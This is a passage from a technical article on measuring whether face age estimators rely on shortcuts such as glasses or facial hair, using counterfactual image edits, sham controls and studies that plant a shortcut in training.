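Null edits can also make unintended changes. In Alavi's tests on pictures of birds and cars, up to 23% of null edits changed the type of background, according to a separate detector. Each car picture also contained a second object, which the null edits changed in about 68% of cases, almost as often as the real edits did. If null edits of portraits sometimes added glasses, subtracting their effect would remove part of what the auditor wanted to measure.

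A control also has to resemble the real edit closely. Replacing one water scene with another shouldn't matter much to a bird classifier that relies on whether the background is land or water. But when Alavi compared same-type replacements with minor pixel changes, the replacements wrongly counted as evidence of a shortcut in 14 of 64 tests, and in none once the comparison included another same-type replacement. The effects behind these false alarms were small compared with the real ones. On one set of bird pictures, removing the usual type of background lowered the classifier's score by 8.6 to 9.1 units, while a same-type replacement lowered it by 1.6 to 2.3.

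For glasses, the equivalent control is to replace one pair with another on someone already wearing them. A bare face has no pair to replace, so the auditor has to rely on a sham edit that repaints the eyes. But frames have sharp edges and reflections that bare skin lacks, and the decoder may leave different traces on them, which the sham edit won't cancel. Blurring both pictures slightly would weaken the traces while leaving the frames clearly visible. If the net shift disappears after a light blur, it probably didn't come from the frames.

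### Skin that the edit hides or replaces

Frames can also lower an age estimate by hiding creases, as may have happened in NIST's border photographs. If the frames themselves add seven years and covering the creases takes off two, the estimate rises by five. That is the right answer if the auditor wants to know how putting on glasses changes this person's estimate, but it understates how strongly the regressor responds to the frames.

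To separate the two effects, the auditor could paint a plain skin-coloured shape over the pixels that the frames would cover. If this lowers the estimate by two years, hidden creases may explain the drop. The test isn't conclusive, because a blank shape across the eyes is itself unusual, and the regressor may be reacting to that.

Subtracting the sham shift cancels the average effect of the repainted eyelids and skin, as long as both edits produce similar skin. But the size of that effect may depend on age. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found that most of the editors it tested preserved identity less well on older faces in one dataset, CelebSET, but found no clear trend in CelebA. Auditors should therefore examine sham shifts separately for young and old faces.

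### A generator that associates glasses with age

An image generator may have learned the same correlation between glasses and age as the regressor, so it may draw an older person's eyes behind the glasses. If the added wrinkles raise the predicted age by two years, the net shift includes those two years.

Researchers noticed this kind of entanglement well before diffusion models became common. *InterFaceGAN* (2020), which extends *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019), edits faces made by a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. The method finds one direction in the space of codes for glasses and another for age, and then adds glasses by moving the code along the glasses direction. Let $n_g$ and $n_a$ be these directions, each with a length of 1. A move of size $\alpha$ along the glasses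 direction also moves the code along the age direction by

$$\alpha\,(n_g\cdot n_a).$$

This is zero only if the directions are at right angles. In GANs trained on celebrity portraits they weren't, and adding glasses could make a face look older. A proposed fix, conditional manipulation, instead moves the code along $n_g-(n_g\cdot n_a)\,n_a$, which has no component in the age direction. It removes only the ageing that a single straight direction captures, so the edit could still add some wrinkles along with the glasses.

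In *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) use a controlled experiment to show how correlated training data can produce this problem. They trained editors on coloured digits and asked them to change the digit but keep its hue. For one editor, the average hue error was 1.3% of the colour scale when digit and hue were unrelated in the training data, but 10.4% when each digit had its own narrow range of hues. The editor still drew the requested digit 99% of the time, so checking only the digit would have missed the problem. Giving 1% of the training digits a random hue reduced the error to 2.7%, but it was still 8.5% in a slightly different version of the editor. Portrait collections include many young people with glasses, so the entanglement in a face editor may not be severe, but some may remain.

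Diffusion models have similar problems with faces. In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) built an editor that extracts a semantic code (the "semantic abduction" of the title), much like the one in Diff-AE-RE, and keeps it fixed while a diffusion model redraws the picture with a changed label. In early trials, edits to a person's smile sometimes removed their glasses or hair. To reduce this, the researchers gave the model four more labels to hold fixed: male, bald, wearing lipstick and wearing a hat. Age wasn't one of them, so nothing in the model explicitly keeps age fixed when it adds glasses.

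*Causal-Adapter* (2026) includes an example in the opposite direction, in which a text-guided editor makes a man look old. The edit also gave him glasses with one description of the original photograph, but not with another. This is a single portrait, but it suggests that such editors associate glasses with age and that small differences in wording can bring out the association.

The same experimenters tested three recent editing models on CelebA portraits: Nano Banana 2, Qwen-Image-Edit and Flux.1-Kontext-Dev. After edits that should have changed only baldness, a classifier assigned the correct age group to 56% to 66% of the faces. After edits to beards, the figure was 78% to 92%. Some of these errors may come from the classifier. If it uses baldness as a sign of age, its output could change even when the edit changes nothing else. Similarly, an age estimator that responds to glasses would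 give a higher age after a glasses edit, whether or not the edit had made the face look older.

An auditor can avoid this problem by copying only the frames and their reflections from the edited portrait onto the original. Let $x$ be the original, $x^g$ the full edit and $x^c$ this composite. The paired shift then splits into two parts:

$$f(x^g)-f(x)=\big[f(x^c)-f(x)\big]+\big[f(x^g)-f(x^c)\big].$$

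The first bracket is the effect of the frames with the person's own skin unchanged, and the second is the effect of everything else the editor redrew. If a seven-year shift split into 4.5 and 2.5 years, the redrawn skin would account for more than a third of it. The split is approximate because the frames may not line up with the original face if the editor moved the eyes slightly, and the composite leaves out any shadows the glasses cast.

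### Combinations missing from the training data

If a regressor was trained on hardly any photographs of ten-year-olds with glasses, its estimate for such a child may depend on chance details of training, such as the random starting weights. A large shift after an edit adds glasses is still a real property of that particular model, and a child wearing similar glasses might get through an age check that used it. But another model trained on the same photographs could respond quite differently. Training the regressor several times from different starting weights would show how much the shift varies.

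An editor trained on few images of children with glasses may draw adult-sized frames or older eyes when it edits a child's face. Resampling the training data can't supply combinations that are missing altogether. In the experiment with coloured digits, Monteiro and colleagues resampled the data so that each hue appeared equally often with each digit, to reduce the entanglement between the two. When some combinations never occurred, the hue error fell only from 10.4% to 6.4%.

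An auditor can check whether edited portraits are unusual by training a classifier to distinguish them from real portraits of people with glasses. The edits are probably close to real pictures if the classifier fails, but its success could be due to either a serious flaw or a harmless trace of the decoder. FID is less useful because a few strange pictures of children would barely affect it.

### Which glasses the editor draws

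Both Rasal and colleagues and Monteiro and colleagues edit CelebA's single eyeglasses label, which covers thin wire frames, heavy black ones and sunglasses alike. If the editor draws style $k$ in a share $p_k$ of its pictures, and that style shifts the estimate by $\Delta_k$ years, the average shift is

$$\bar\Delta=\sum_k p_k\,\Delta_k .$$

The result depends on which glasses the editor draws as well as on the regressor. Suppose heavy frames add nine years to the predicted age, wire frames add three and sunglasses add six. An editor that draws heavy frames in 70% of pictures, wire frames in 20% and sunglasses in 10% gives an average shift of 7.5 years. If 20% of the people using the age check wear heavy frames, 75% wear wire frames and 5% wear sunglasses, their average shift is 4.4 years.

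Asking for one style of glasses at a time gives a separate result for each, but the wording may also change the face. Captions that mention "reading glasses" probably tend to describe older people, so the phrase may make the editor draw older skin. A comparison of reading glasses with sunglasses could then reflect the editor's learned associations between each style and its wearers. Descriptions of shape and material are less likely to cause this. Sunglasses also need a different control, because dark lenses hide the eyes completely and a sham edit leaves them visible.

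### Three formal tests of an editor

Monteiro and colleagues took three tests from Judea Pearl's theory of causality, in which a counterfactual describes what would have happened if one thing had been different. Let $E(x,g,g')$ be the picture an editor returns for a face $x$, where $g$ indicates whether the face has glasses before the edit and $g'$ whether it should have them after it.

**Composition** requires that an edit requesting the current state change nothing, so $E(x,g,g)=x$. To test this on a bare face, the auditor requests a bare face and measures how far the result is from the original. Repeating the edit can make small losses more visible. One of the digit editors was off by 6.0 units after one such edit and by 17.4 after ten. A version that ignored the original image was off by 19.0, so the repeated edits had erased most of what was particular to the image. An age audit should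 also measure the change in years, because a regressor can react strongly to a small change in the pixels.

*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter version in which the order of edits shouldn't matter. Adding glasses and then a smile should give the same picture as adding both at once.

**Effectiveness** requires that the edited picture has the attributes the user asked for. If $\hat G$ is a classifier that detects glasses, then $\hat G(E(x,g,g'))$ should equal $g'$. The same test applies to other attributes, such as age and expression, which should stay as they were. In practice, researchers train a model to stand in for a perfect judge of these attributes, and the model can learn shortcuts of its own. Monteiro and colleagues trained a digit classifier on data in which hue was a strong clue to the digit. It classified 90.7% of unbiased pictures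 correctly, compared with 99.2% for a classifier trained on unbiased data. Resampling the biased data to balance it raised accuracy to 96.7%.

Using the biased classifiers hardly changed the ranking of the editors. This is reassuring for someone choosing an editor, but an auditor needs to know how many years an edit added. A biased age estimator could get that badly wrong even if it ranked every editor correctly.

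**Reversibility** requires that undoing an edit restores the original: $E(E(x,g,g'),g',g)=x$. Adding glasses and then removing them should give back the same eyes. This requirement makes sense only if the edit loses no information. Sunglasses hide the eyes, so an editor that works from the edited picture alone can't restore the eyes exactly unless the picture still contains traces of them.

*Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that an editor that returns every picture unchanged passes two of these tests perfectly, even though it is useless. The scores therefore have to be read together.

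### How recent editors score on glasses

*Causal-Adapter* and Rasal et al. report these scores for adding or removing glasses in CelebA-HQ portraits. The first two columns are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number out of 100. The other two are pixel distances, where lower is better.

| Editor | Glasses as requested | Smile preserved | Composition | Reversibility |
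|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* | 3.4 | 97.8 | not reported | not reported |
| Rasal and colleagues, no guidance | 93.3 | 93.5 | 0.007 | 0.048 |
| Rasal and colleagues, guidance scale 2 | 96.9 | 99.1 | 0.130 | 0.185 |
| Rasal and colleagues, guidance scale 3 | 97.7 | 99.3 | 0.174 | 0.222 |
| *Causal-Adapter* | 99.3 | 96.9 | 0.010 | 0.049 |

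The editor in the top row preserved the smile in nearly every picture but almost never changed the glasses. With Rasal and colleagues' editor, stronger guidance made the glasses match the request more reliably but also altered more of the face. *Causal-Adapter* did well at both changing the glasses and preserving the rest of the face, so this trade-off isn't inevitable.

None of these scores measures whether adding glasses made anyone look older, because the classifiers checked only for glasses and smiles. The pictures were also too small for such a test. Both studies scored them at 64 by 64 pixels, so each pixel covers the area of 16 pixels in the portraits that Ha and Bender edited, and fine wrinkles at the corner of an eye would be practically invisible.

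### Why passing the tests is not enough

Consider two imaginary editors. When editor A adds or removes glasses, it leaves the amount of wrinkling $w$ as it was. Editor B adds $c$ units of wrinkling whenever it adds glasses and takes them away whenever it removes glasses:

$$\text{A: } w'=w \qquad\qquad \text{B: } w'=w+c\,(g'-g).$$

When the requested state is the same as the current one ($g'=g$), editor B changes nothing, so it passes the composition test. Adding and then removing glasses restores the original wrinkles, so it passes the reversibility test. The glasses appear when they should, so it also passes the effectiveness test for glasses. The order of edits makes no difference either. Yet editor B ages everyone it gives glasses to, so a regressor that ignored glasses but used wrinkles would appear to depend on glasses.

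This can happen because, as Monteiro and colleagues note, counterfactuals satisfy the three requirements in every causal model. An editor can therefore pass the tests with edits that would be correct in some possible world but not in ours. Editor B would be right in a world where wearing glasses causes wrinkles. Photographs of different people can't rule that world out, because they show only that glasses and wrinkles tend to occur together. We know from other evidence that glasses don't cause wrinkles, and an auditor has to add that knowledge to the test.

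Adding age to the list of attributes that must stay the same would expose editor B, provided the auditor has an age estimator that glasses don't influence. The audit is meant to find out whether an estimator has that property, so the check risks being circular. An estimator trained only on crops that leave out the eyes would avoid this, but it would also miss the skin around the eyes, where an inpainting edit makes most of its changes.

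*Causal-Adapter* also acknowledges that recovering the original face doesn't guarantee that the edited face is the one that would have existed, even though its editor restored faces well after adding and then removing glasses. Rasal and colleagues likewise note that different codes can explain a photograph equally well but produce different edits.

### Auditing the edits themselves

No formal test can settle whether an edit changed only its target, so a person or a model has to inspect the images. Alavi used a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to check edits for a classifier that recognised blond hair in CelebA and used gender as a shortcut. One of the proposed edits changed the person's gender. The model rejected edits that seemed to change the hair colour or failed to make the requested change. Two other models then audited 33 of the accepted edits and flagged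 11 as having changed the hair colour or the person.

With so few pictures, the 95% interval for this error rate runs from about 18% to 52%. PEEL discards a type of edit if the error rate could plausibly exceed 15%, so it discarded this one, even though gender was a shortcut in that dataset. The audit showed that the edit was unsuitable for the test, which isn't evidence that the classifier ignored gender.

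The true error rate may be higher than one in three, because the automatic judges miss many faulty edits. On pictures of birds and cars, Alavi used exact outlines of the main object to identify edits that had redrawn it. The judges flagged only 43% to 56% of those edits. They wrongly flagged at most 3.6% of the accepted edits that had left the object intact. Such judges are useful for rejecting an editor that does obvious damage, but an edit that passes could still have changed the face.

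### Identity scores and human raters

Many studies of face editing report an identity score, which measures how similar the lists of numbers are that a face recognition network produces for the original and edited portraits. A low score indicates that the editor drew a different person. A high score is much weaker evidence that the person's apparent age is unchanged, because face recognition is meant to match photographs taken years apart. An edit that adds two years' worth of wrinkles would hardly lower the score. In Ha and Bender's searches, which often pushed the estimated age towards 80, one method still produced faces that counted as the same person 93% of the time.

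Perceptual distances have a different weakness, because they also count the change made by the glasses themselves. On the measure *Causal-Adapter* uses, its edits scored 0.084 and those of Rasal and colleagues scored 0.096, where lower means closer to the original. Part of such a gap could come from one editor drawing thinner frames.

People can judge age directly from the portraits, but glasses may raise their guesses too. Raters should therefore see the edited and sham portraits with the same area covered, such as the area of the frames and lenses. Covering that area leaves the skin next to the frames visible but hides the eyes and skin behind the lenses.

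With 40 guesses for each version of each face, 50 faces would be enough to detect an average ageing effect of half a year, if guesses about one picture have a standard deviation of five years and raters' errors are independent. The difference between the two versions' average guesses would have a standard error of about 1.1 years for one face and about 0.16 years when averaged across all 50.

### Keeping only the edits that pass

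Discarding bad edits can bias the average, even if every remaining edit is good, when the filter rejects some kinds of glasses more often than others. Suppose half of 100 edits have heavy frames and raise the estimated age by ten years, while the other half have light frames and raise it by two. The average increase is six years. If a filter rejects 60% of the heavy-frame edits as unnatural but only 10% of the light-frame edits, 20 heavy and 45 light ones remain, and the average falls to about 4.5 years.

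Alavi makes the same point for classifiers. PEEL's guarantees assume that a filter's decisions don't depend on the content of the picture. If the filter tends to reject valid edits that change the prediction, the remaining edits understate the model's dependence. The problem is likely to be worse when a filter rejects most edits, and in Alavi's main test on CelebA, the filter accepted only 19% of them.

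Filtering by estimated age would be especially harmful. An auditor might reject any glasses edit that raises a second age regressor's estimate by more than three years, on the assumption that it aged the face. If that regressor also depends on glasses, the filter removes the portraits in which the glasses had the most effect. Filters should use criteria that don't involve an age estimate, such as whether the frames are complete and sit on the nose, and the auditor should set them before looking at any shifts.

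Even then, it helps to calculate how much the rejected edits could change the average shift. If a filter keeps 80% of edits with an average shift of five years, and the rejected ones could plausibly have shifts anywhere from zero to 12 years, the average for all the portraits is between 4.0 and 6.4 years. If the filter keeps only 19%, the same assumptions give a range of about 1.0 to 10.7 years.

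## Comparing drawn edits with generated edits

Repeating a test with a different editing tool is a useful check because different tools make different unwanted changes. If a simple drawing and an image generator raised a regressor's estimates by the same amount, the increase would be unlikely to come from either tool's flaws. Ha and Bender used only one editor. Sarridis and colleagues compared two, but on beard stubble, moustaches, lipstick and eye make-up, not glasses. Their results therefore show how much the choice of tool can matter, but can't confirm or correct the seven-year figure.

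### Drawn overlays on children's faces

The main tests used a program that finds landmarks on the face and draws the feature in the matching place, the same way every time. The drawings are deliberately crude and resemble marker pen or ordinary cosmetics. Every pixel outside the drawing stays the same, so any change in the estimate must come from the drawing, and the test doesn't need a sham edit to correct for repainting.

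The photographs came from three public collections, UTKFace, Adience and FairFace, and showed only children, almost all of them under 13. Three of the seven models specialise in faces: FairFace (trained on the collection of the same name), MiVOLO and ViT-Age. MetaCLIP2 and SigLIP2 are general image-and-text models fine-tuned to predict age groups. Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.6 are chatbot-style models that output a number when given a written question about the person's age.

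Averaged over all models and collections, stubble added 2.9 years and lipstick 1.6, while the moustache (+0.1) and eye make-up (−0.2) made almost no difference. The table shows each model's lowest and highest result across the three collections, next to its average error on unedited photographs.

| Model | MAE, unedited (years) | Shift from stubble (years) | Shift from lipstick (years) | Flip rate from stubble |
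|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 3.2 | 0.2 to 1.5 | −0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2% to 7.3% |
| ViT-Age | 3.3 | 2.3 to 4.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 10.1% to 37.3% |
| FairFace | 3.4 | 1.3 to 5.6 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 7.6% to 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 4.4 | 1.8 to 3.3 | 0.8 to 1.7 | 7.4% to 16.5% |
| MiVOLO | 5.1 | 6.8 to 8.6 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 42.5% to 61.4% |
| SigLIP2 | 7.3 | 1.2 to 2.8 | 4.1 to 8.6 | 11.3% to 21.0% |
| MetaCLIP2 | 9.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 | 1.0 to 4.0 | 14.4% to 23.6% |

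Stubble added about 7 to 9 years to MiVOLO's estimates and at most 1.5 to LLaVA-1.6's. Excluding MiVOLO reduces the average shift from stubble from 2.9 years to 2.1. SigLIP2 responded modestly to stubble but very strongly to lipstick, so a model that passes a test for one feature can fail a test for another. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is also a poor predictor of how much a model responds to these edits. The top three models in the table have almost the same MAE, but their largest shifts from stubble are 1.5, 4.1 and 5.6 years.

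The size of the shift also depends on the photographs. The same stubble drawing raised the FairFace model's estimates by 1.3 years on the FairFace collection and by 5.6 years on Adience. A shift measured on one collection, such as Ha and Bender's on CelebA-HQ, may therefore not hold for the same regressor on other photographs.

On average, stubble flipped 20.8% of the decisions that had been correct, lipstick 9.9%, eye make-up 4.8% and the moustache 2.5%. Eye make-up raised some estimates and lowered others, so it moved some children past the threshold of 13 even though it slightly lowered the average estimate. Stubble had mixed effects on MetaCLIP2 as well. On the FairFace photographs, it added only half a year on average but flipped 16% of the correct decisions. It also moved about 5% of all the children from a wrong decision to a correct one, which the flip rate doesn't count.

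A drawn beard leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, but the model may not recognise it as hair. It might treat dark marks on a chin as shadow or rough skin. Drawing the same marks on the forehead, where no beard grows, would help to distinguish these possibilities. Sarridis and colleagues don't report such a control.

### Differences by sex and race

Sarridis and colleagues also averaged the seven models' flip rates on the FairFace photographs by sex and race. Eye make-up flipped 4.8% of correct decisions for girls and 2.4% for boys, and lipstick flipped 10.2% for girls and 7.8% for boys. The gaps between girls and boys were smaller for stubble (19.2% and 17.9%) and the moustache (2.0% and 1.9%). Stubble flipped the largest share of correct decisions for Indian children (24.0%) and Black children (23.7%), and the smallest for East Asian children (13.9%).

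These figures have no confidence intervals. Judging by the intervals for the overall FairFace results, this group had roughly 1,250 children. If about half were girls, the 1.3-point gap for stubble could easily be chance, while the gap for eye make-up probably isn't. MiVOLO accounts for nearly half of the average flip rate from stubble, so the differences by race may come mostly from that one model.

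A higher flip rate doesn't necessarily mean a stronger response, because the flip rate also depends on the original estimates. The average shift in years for each group would show which had the stronger response, but the study reports only flip rates.

### The same features from an image generator

Sarridis and colleagues then replaced the drawings with inpainting edits from Stable Diffusion 2. These are the averages for all models and collections:

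| Feature | Shift, drawn (years) | Shift, generated (years) | Flip rate, drawn | Flip rate, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beard | +2.9 | +6.5 | 20.8% | 36.3% |
| Moustache | +0.1 | +2.3 | 2.5% | 15.7% |
| Eye make-up | −0.2 | +0.8 | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| Lipstick | +1.6 | +1.3 | 9.9% | 8.8% |

The bootstrap margins on these shifts are at most half a year, so random variation in which children were sampled can't explain the differences for beards and moustaches. Beards had the largest effect with both tools, but lipstick had the second-highest flip rate when drawn and the lowest when generated.

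Sarridis and colleagues conclude that more realistic changes can have a stronger effect on the models. This is plausible because training photographs contain many real beards and few drawn ones. The drawn moustache may have had so little effect because the models didn't recognise it as a moustache.

The generator may also have made the children look older. Most people with beards in its training pictures were presumably men, so asking for a beard could also produce a heavier jaw or coarser skin. *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026) reports that a newer editor, Flux Kontext, often changes a person's identity, especially in large edits such as adding a beard.

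The lipstick result is evidence against one version of this explanation, in which repainting adds the same number of years whatever the prompt asks for. In that case, generated lipstick should have caused a larger shift than drawn lipstick, and it didn't, though fainter generated lipstick could have offset the added years. The results would fit ageing that comes specifically with facial hair, or ageing that increases with the size of the repainted area.

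Another, simpler possibility is that the generator produced fuller beards than the stubble shown in the drawings. Sarridis and colleagues don't describe the prompts or masks they used.

They report no sham edits or human ratings, which could help separate these explanations. A sham edit could use a prompt for a bare chin. If that alone added about 3.6 years, repainting would account for the whole difference between the two beard results. If it added nothing, the generator could still be making the children look older only when the prompt specifies a beard.

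To test whether the generator changed more than the hair, people can guess the ages with the beard and the matching area of the sham picture covered. If the bearded version still looks older, the generator changed something else too. Another test is to paste only the generated hair onto the original photograph and run the models again. If the shift stayed near 6.5 years, that would suggest the hair itself caused it.

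*When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) used a similar combination of checks on retinal images. The researchers used separate classifiers to test whether an edit had preserved the eye's identity and the patient's sex, and asked human readers whether two images showed the same eye. When they tuned one editing method for realism and successful edits, readers judged the edited image to show a different eye more often than the same eye. But raters can reveal only the changes they are asked about. Balakrishnan and colleagues found an unintended change in their synthetic faces but couldn't include it in their analysis because no one had annotated it.

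These results don't provide a correction for glasses. If generated and drawn glasses differed by the same factor as the two kinds of beard, Ha and Bender's seven-year effect would fall to about three years with a drawn pair; with the factor for lipstick, it would rise to almost nine. Drawing frames onto the same portraits would test this. Glasses are rigid and have sharp edges, so a drawn pair might look more convincing than drawn hair.

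### A conclusion that survived a change of editor

*Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (Wen, Madinei and Eckstein, 2026) found that its main result did not depend on which image editor was used. The study used the image generator Nano Banana 2 to remove one object at a time from 307 photographs, producing 1,306 edited pictures. People and 19 vision-language models then described the scenes. An object counted as important if removing it changed the meaning of the descriptions a lot. Two groups of people agreed on the most important object in 73% of scenes, while the models agreed with people in only 57% to 65%.

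To check whether the editor was responsible for their results, Wen and colleagues remade all 1,306 pictures with MAT, an inpainting model based on a GAN instead of diffusion, and ran all 19 models on them. The gap between models and people remained, and the models' descriptions still depended more on an object's size than people's did. MAT sometimes leaves visible traces that Nano Banana 2 doesn't, so it is unlikely that the same flaw produced both results. The check is incomplete because Wen and colleagues don't mention collecting new human descriptions of MAT's pictures.

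They also measured how much Nano Banana 2 had changed outside the masked area. In one picture, removing a television also removed its glow on the wall. These outside changes were only weakly related to the size of the removed object. With one exception, they were also linked to changes in the descriptions about as strongly for people as for the models, so they can't explain why the models depend more on size.

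This conclusion was more likely to hold across editing tools than a figure in years. It compares models with people, so a flaw that affects both descriptions in the same way largely cancels out. An age shift has no such comparison, so it includes the effect of everything the editor does to the face. Beards, for example, had the largest effect with both tools, but that effect was more than twice as large with one tool as with the other.

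### How well current editors preserve a face

Image editors newer than Stable Diffusion 2 (2022) produce much better pictures, but they still change more of a face than the user asks for. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, describes a trade-off between following an instruction and preserving the person's identity, and concludes that no model has satisfactorily resolved it.

*Localize, Don't Beautify* (Ilyosbekov, 2026) tested five configurations of commercial editors, including GPT Image 2.6, Nano Banana 2.1 and FLUX 3, on previews of cosmetic surgery. The prompts told the editors not to smooth the skin or remove wrinkles, but edits to the jaw and neck still smoothed wrinkles on the forehead and around the eyes. A glasses edit with this side effect would make people look younger and so hide part of the effect of the frames. But a request for a facelift already suggests a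 younger face, so other requests may have different side effects.

Pasting only the requested region back onto the original photograph almost eliminated the changes elsewhere. The median colour difference in the upper face fell from 3.14 to 0.04, while the change in the target region fell only from 6.6 to 6.1. This was a small pilot with 15 synthetic faces and one output per condition. The method can't prevent changes to the skin around the eyes in a glasses edit.

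FLUX 3 scored best on identity in Ilyosbekov's test partly because it returned nearly unchanged pictures when asked for a facelift.

*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* includes a test with glasses and hats in which each portrait was edited four times in a row. Over the four edits, a face recognition score fell by an average of 25% to 34% for four of the five editors tested on CelebA, and by 90% for the fifth. To check whether the accessories themselves lowered the score, the researchers compared unedited portraits with and without glasses or hats and found almost no difference. However, they had selected only portraits that scored above 0.95, so the comparison was unlikely to show a difference.

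The four better editors also made 8 to 14 unrequested changes per 100 accessory edits, more often on men than on women. Nano Banana made 15 per 100 on men and 7 on women. The count includes added facial hair but not wrinkles. Ha and Bender found that glasses had a stronger effect on men's estimated ages than on women's. An editor that sometimes added stubble along with glasses could produce this difference, and inspecting their edited portraits would show whether this happened.

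*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) directly measured changes in apparent age across 5,040 edits of 84 portraits, made with three open-weight editors. On a five-point scale, both AI judges and human raters put the average change in age close to "no change". This is mildly reassuring, but such a coarse scale could easily miss a change of two or three years, and older-looking and younger-looking results can cancel in an average. Most of the prompts asked for occupations or personal circumstances rather than beards or glasses, and two of the 20 asked for signs of ageing.

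The AI judges in that study also found that 62% to 71% of the edits lightened the person's skin. On a sample of 500 edits, human raters saw a smaller average change in skin tone than the AI judges did. An age regressor might respond to such a change even if the person's apparent age stayed the same.

### Retraining on drawn overlays

Sarridis and colleagues also tested whether training could make age checks less sensitive to the drawings. They froze each model's features and trained a small classifier to separate children from adults, using FairFace photographs that included some children with overlays. The best method, BPA, groups similar training images and gives some groups more weight. It produced a large improvement even when the number of overlaid pictures was only 1% of the number of children's photographs. With MiVOLO's features, stubble flipped 3.7% of correct decisions after BPA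 training, compared with about 34% after ordinary training on the same pictures.

However, the overlays appeared only on children in the training data, and the test included only children. A classifier that learned to treat drawn stubble as a sign of childhood would score well while relying on a new shortcut. Testing the classifiers on adults with the same drawings would expose this shortcut, and testing them on generated beards would show whether the improvement holds for another editing tool.

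## Experiments that plant or remove a shortcut in training

Nobody knows how strongly Ha and Bender's regressor depends on glasses, so we can't check their seven-year figure against a correct answer. Researchers come closer to having one when they control the training data. They can train one model on data where a shortcut always accompanies the target, and another on data where the two are unrelated. Editing the shortcut should then change the first model's predictions a lot and the second's hardly at all. If the second model's predictions change just as much, something is wrong with the edit.

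Planting or removing a shortcut in training is a stronger test than inspecting edited pictures, because it checks the whole procedure from the edit to the measured change. But the studies described here all test classifiers, so they report changes in scores and accuracy instead of changes in predicted age.

### Pacemakers, chest drains, rulers and smiles

Many people with heart disease have pacemakers, so a classifier trained to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays could learn to detect the device instead. Weng and colleagues tested for this by adding and removing pacemakers in the X-rays. As far as they know, nobody had used such edits before to measure how much a model relies on a shortcut.

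The editing method, FastDiME, steers a diffusion model with a classifier that recognises the shortcut and is separate from the classifier under test. At each denoising step, FastDiME estimates the clean image and makes a mask of the areas where the estimate clearly differs from the original. It then restores the original everywhere outside the mask, as in *RePaint*.

The program creates the mask automatically by comparing its estimate with the original image. It starts using the mask only halfway through, because the early estimates are blurry and would differ from the original almost everywhere. In a glasses test, such a mask might follow the frames and leave more of the person's skin unchanged than a box around the eyes would.

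The mask can't prevent collateral changes if the steering classifier has learned a misleading correlation. Weng and colleagues therefore trained their medical steering classifiers only on patients with the disease, so that signs of disease couldn't help identify a pacemaker. For glasses, the equivalent would be to train the classifier on people of about the same age.

They built three training sets for each task, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive cases had the shortcut. At 50%, the shortcut carried no information about the answer. They then flipped the shortcut in a balanced set of test images and recorded how much each classifier's confidence changed. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

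| Task and shortcut | Size of change, 100% | Size, 75% | Size, 50% | Net effect, 100% | Net effect, 75% | Net effect, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 36 | 15 | 12 | 33 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 13 | 7 | 3 | 13 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler | 19 | 10 | 9 | 17.5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Age group, smile | 32 | 17 | 14 | 31.5 | 11 | 2.5 |

The size columns show the main measure Weng and colleagues used, the average size of the change, ignoring its direction. Each net effect is the average of two figures they reported separately, how much adding the shortcut raised the score and how much removing it lowered the score.

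Both measures grow with the correlation in training, as they should. But adding or removing a pacemaker still changed the balanced classifier's confidence by 12 points on average, even though pacemakers didn't predict the label in its training data. That average uses absolute changes, so random disturbances from the editing can't cancel out. The average signed change was only half a point, so an auditor of an age regressor should average the signed changes in predicted age.

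Editing the smiles also seems to have lowered the scores, apart from any effect of smiling. In the balanced classifier, removing a smile lowered the score by 9 points and adding one lowered it by 4. If adding and removing a smile have equal and opposite effects, the editing alone lowered the score by about 6.5 points. The same calculation gives 7 points for the 75% classifier and 4.5 for the 100% one. An auditor who only added smiles would have mistaken this drop for part of the effect of smiling.

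That assumption can fail because confidence scores must stay between 0% and 100%. In the classifier most biased towards chest drains, adding a drain raised the score by 22 points, but removing one lowered it by only 4. Changes in estimated age have no such limits, so they should be easier to interpret.

Accuracy would have revealed some of these problems, but only on test data without the training set's bias. The most biased heart classifier had an AUROC of 0.98 on data like its training set and 0.58 on balanced data. The AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. As *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) points out, an unbiased test set isn't always available, and editing the suspected feature removes the need for one. A fall in accuracy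 also doesn't show which feature the classifier is using as a shortcut. If X-rays with pacemakers also tend to carry text markers, it could be using either.

### A dependence of known size

Controlling the correlation tells researchers which model should depend more on a shortcut, but not by how much. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, avoided this problem by building the dependence into a classifier directly. They took two existing face classifiers and added their outputs:

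$$f_{\text{biased}}(x)=f_{\text{smiling}}(x)+0.3\,f_{\text{arched eyebrows}}(x).$$

They then ran a counterfactual search, which changes a face's latent code until the classifier's score falls by about 0.6. To find out what had changed in the picture, they ran other classifiers on it and calculated the relative change, which is the change in another classifier's score divided by the change in the score the search lowered. On one portrait, the relative change for arched eyebrows was 0.01 when the search used the ordinary smile classifier and 0.97 when it used the biased one.

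The search clearly detected the planted dependence, but 0.97 doesn't measure its size. The coefficient was 0.3, so the eyebrows accounted for only $0.3\times0.97$, or about 29%, of the fall in the biased score. For the same reason, the appearance of glasses in Ha and Bender's searches can't be converted into years. An edit that changed only the eyebrows would recover the 0.3.

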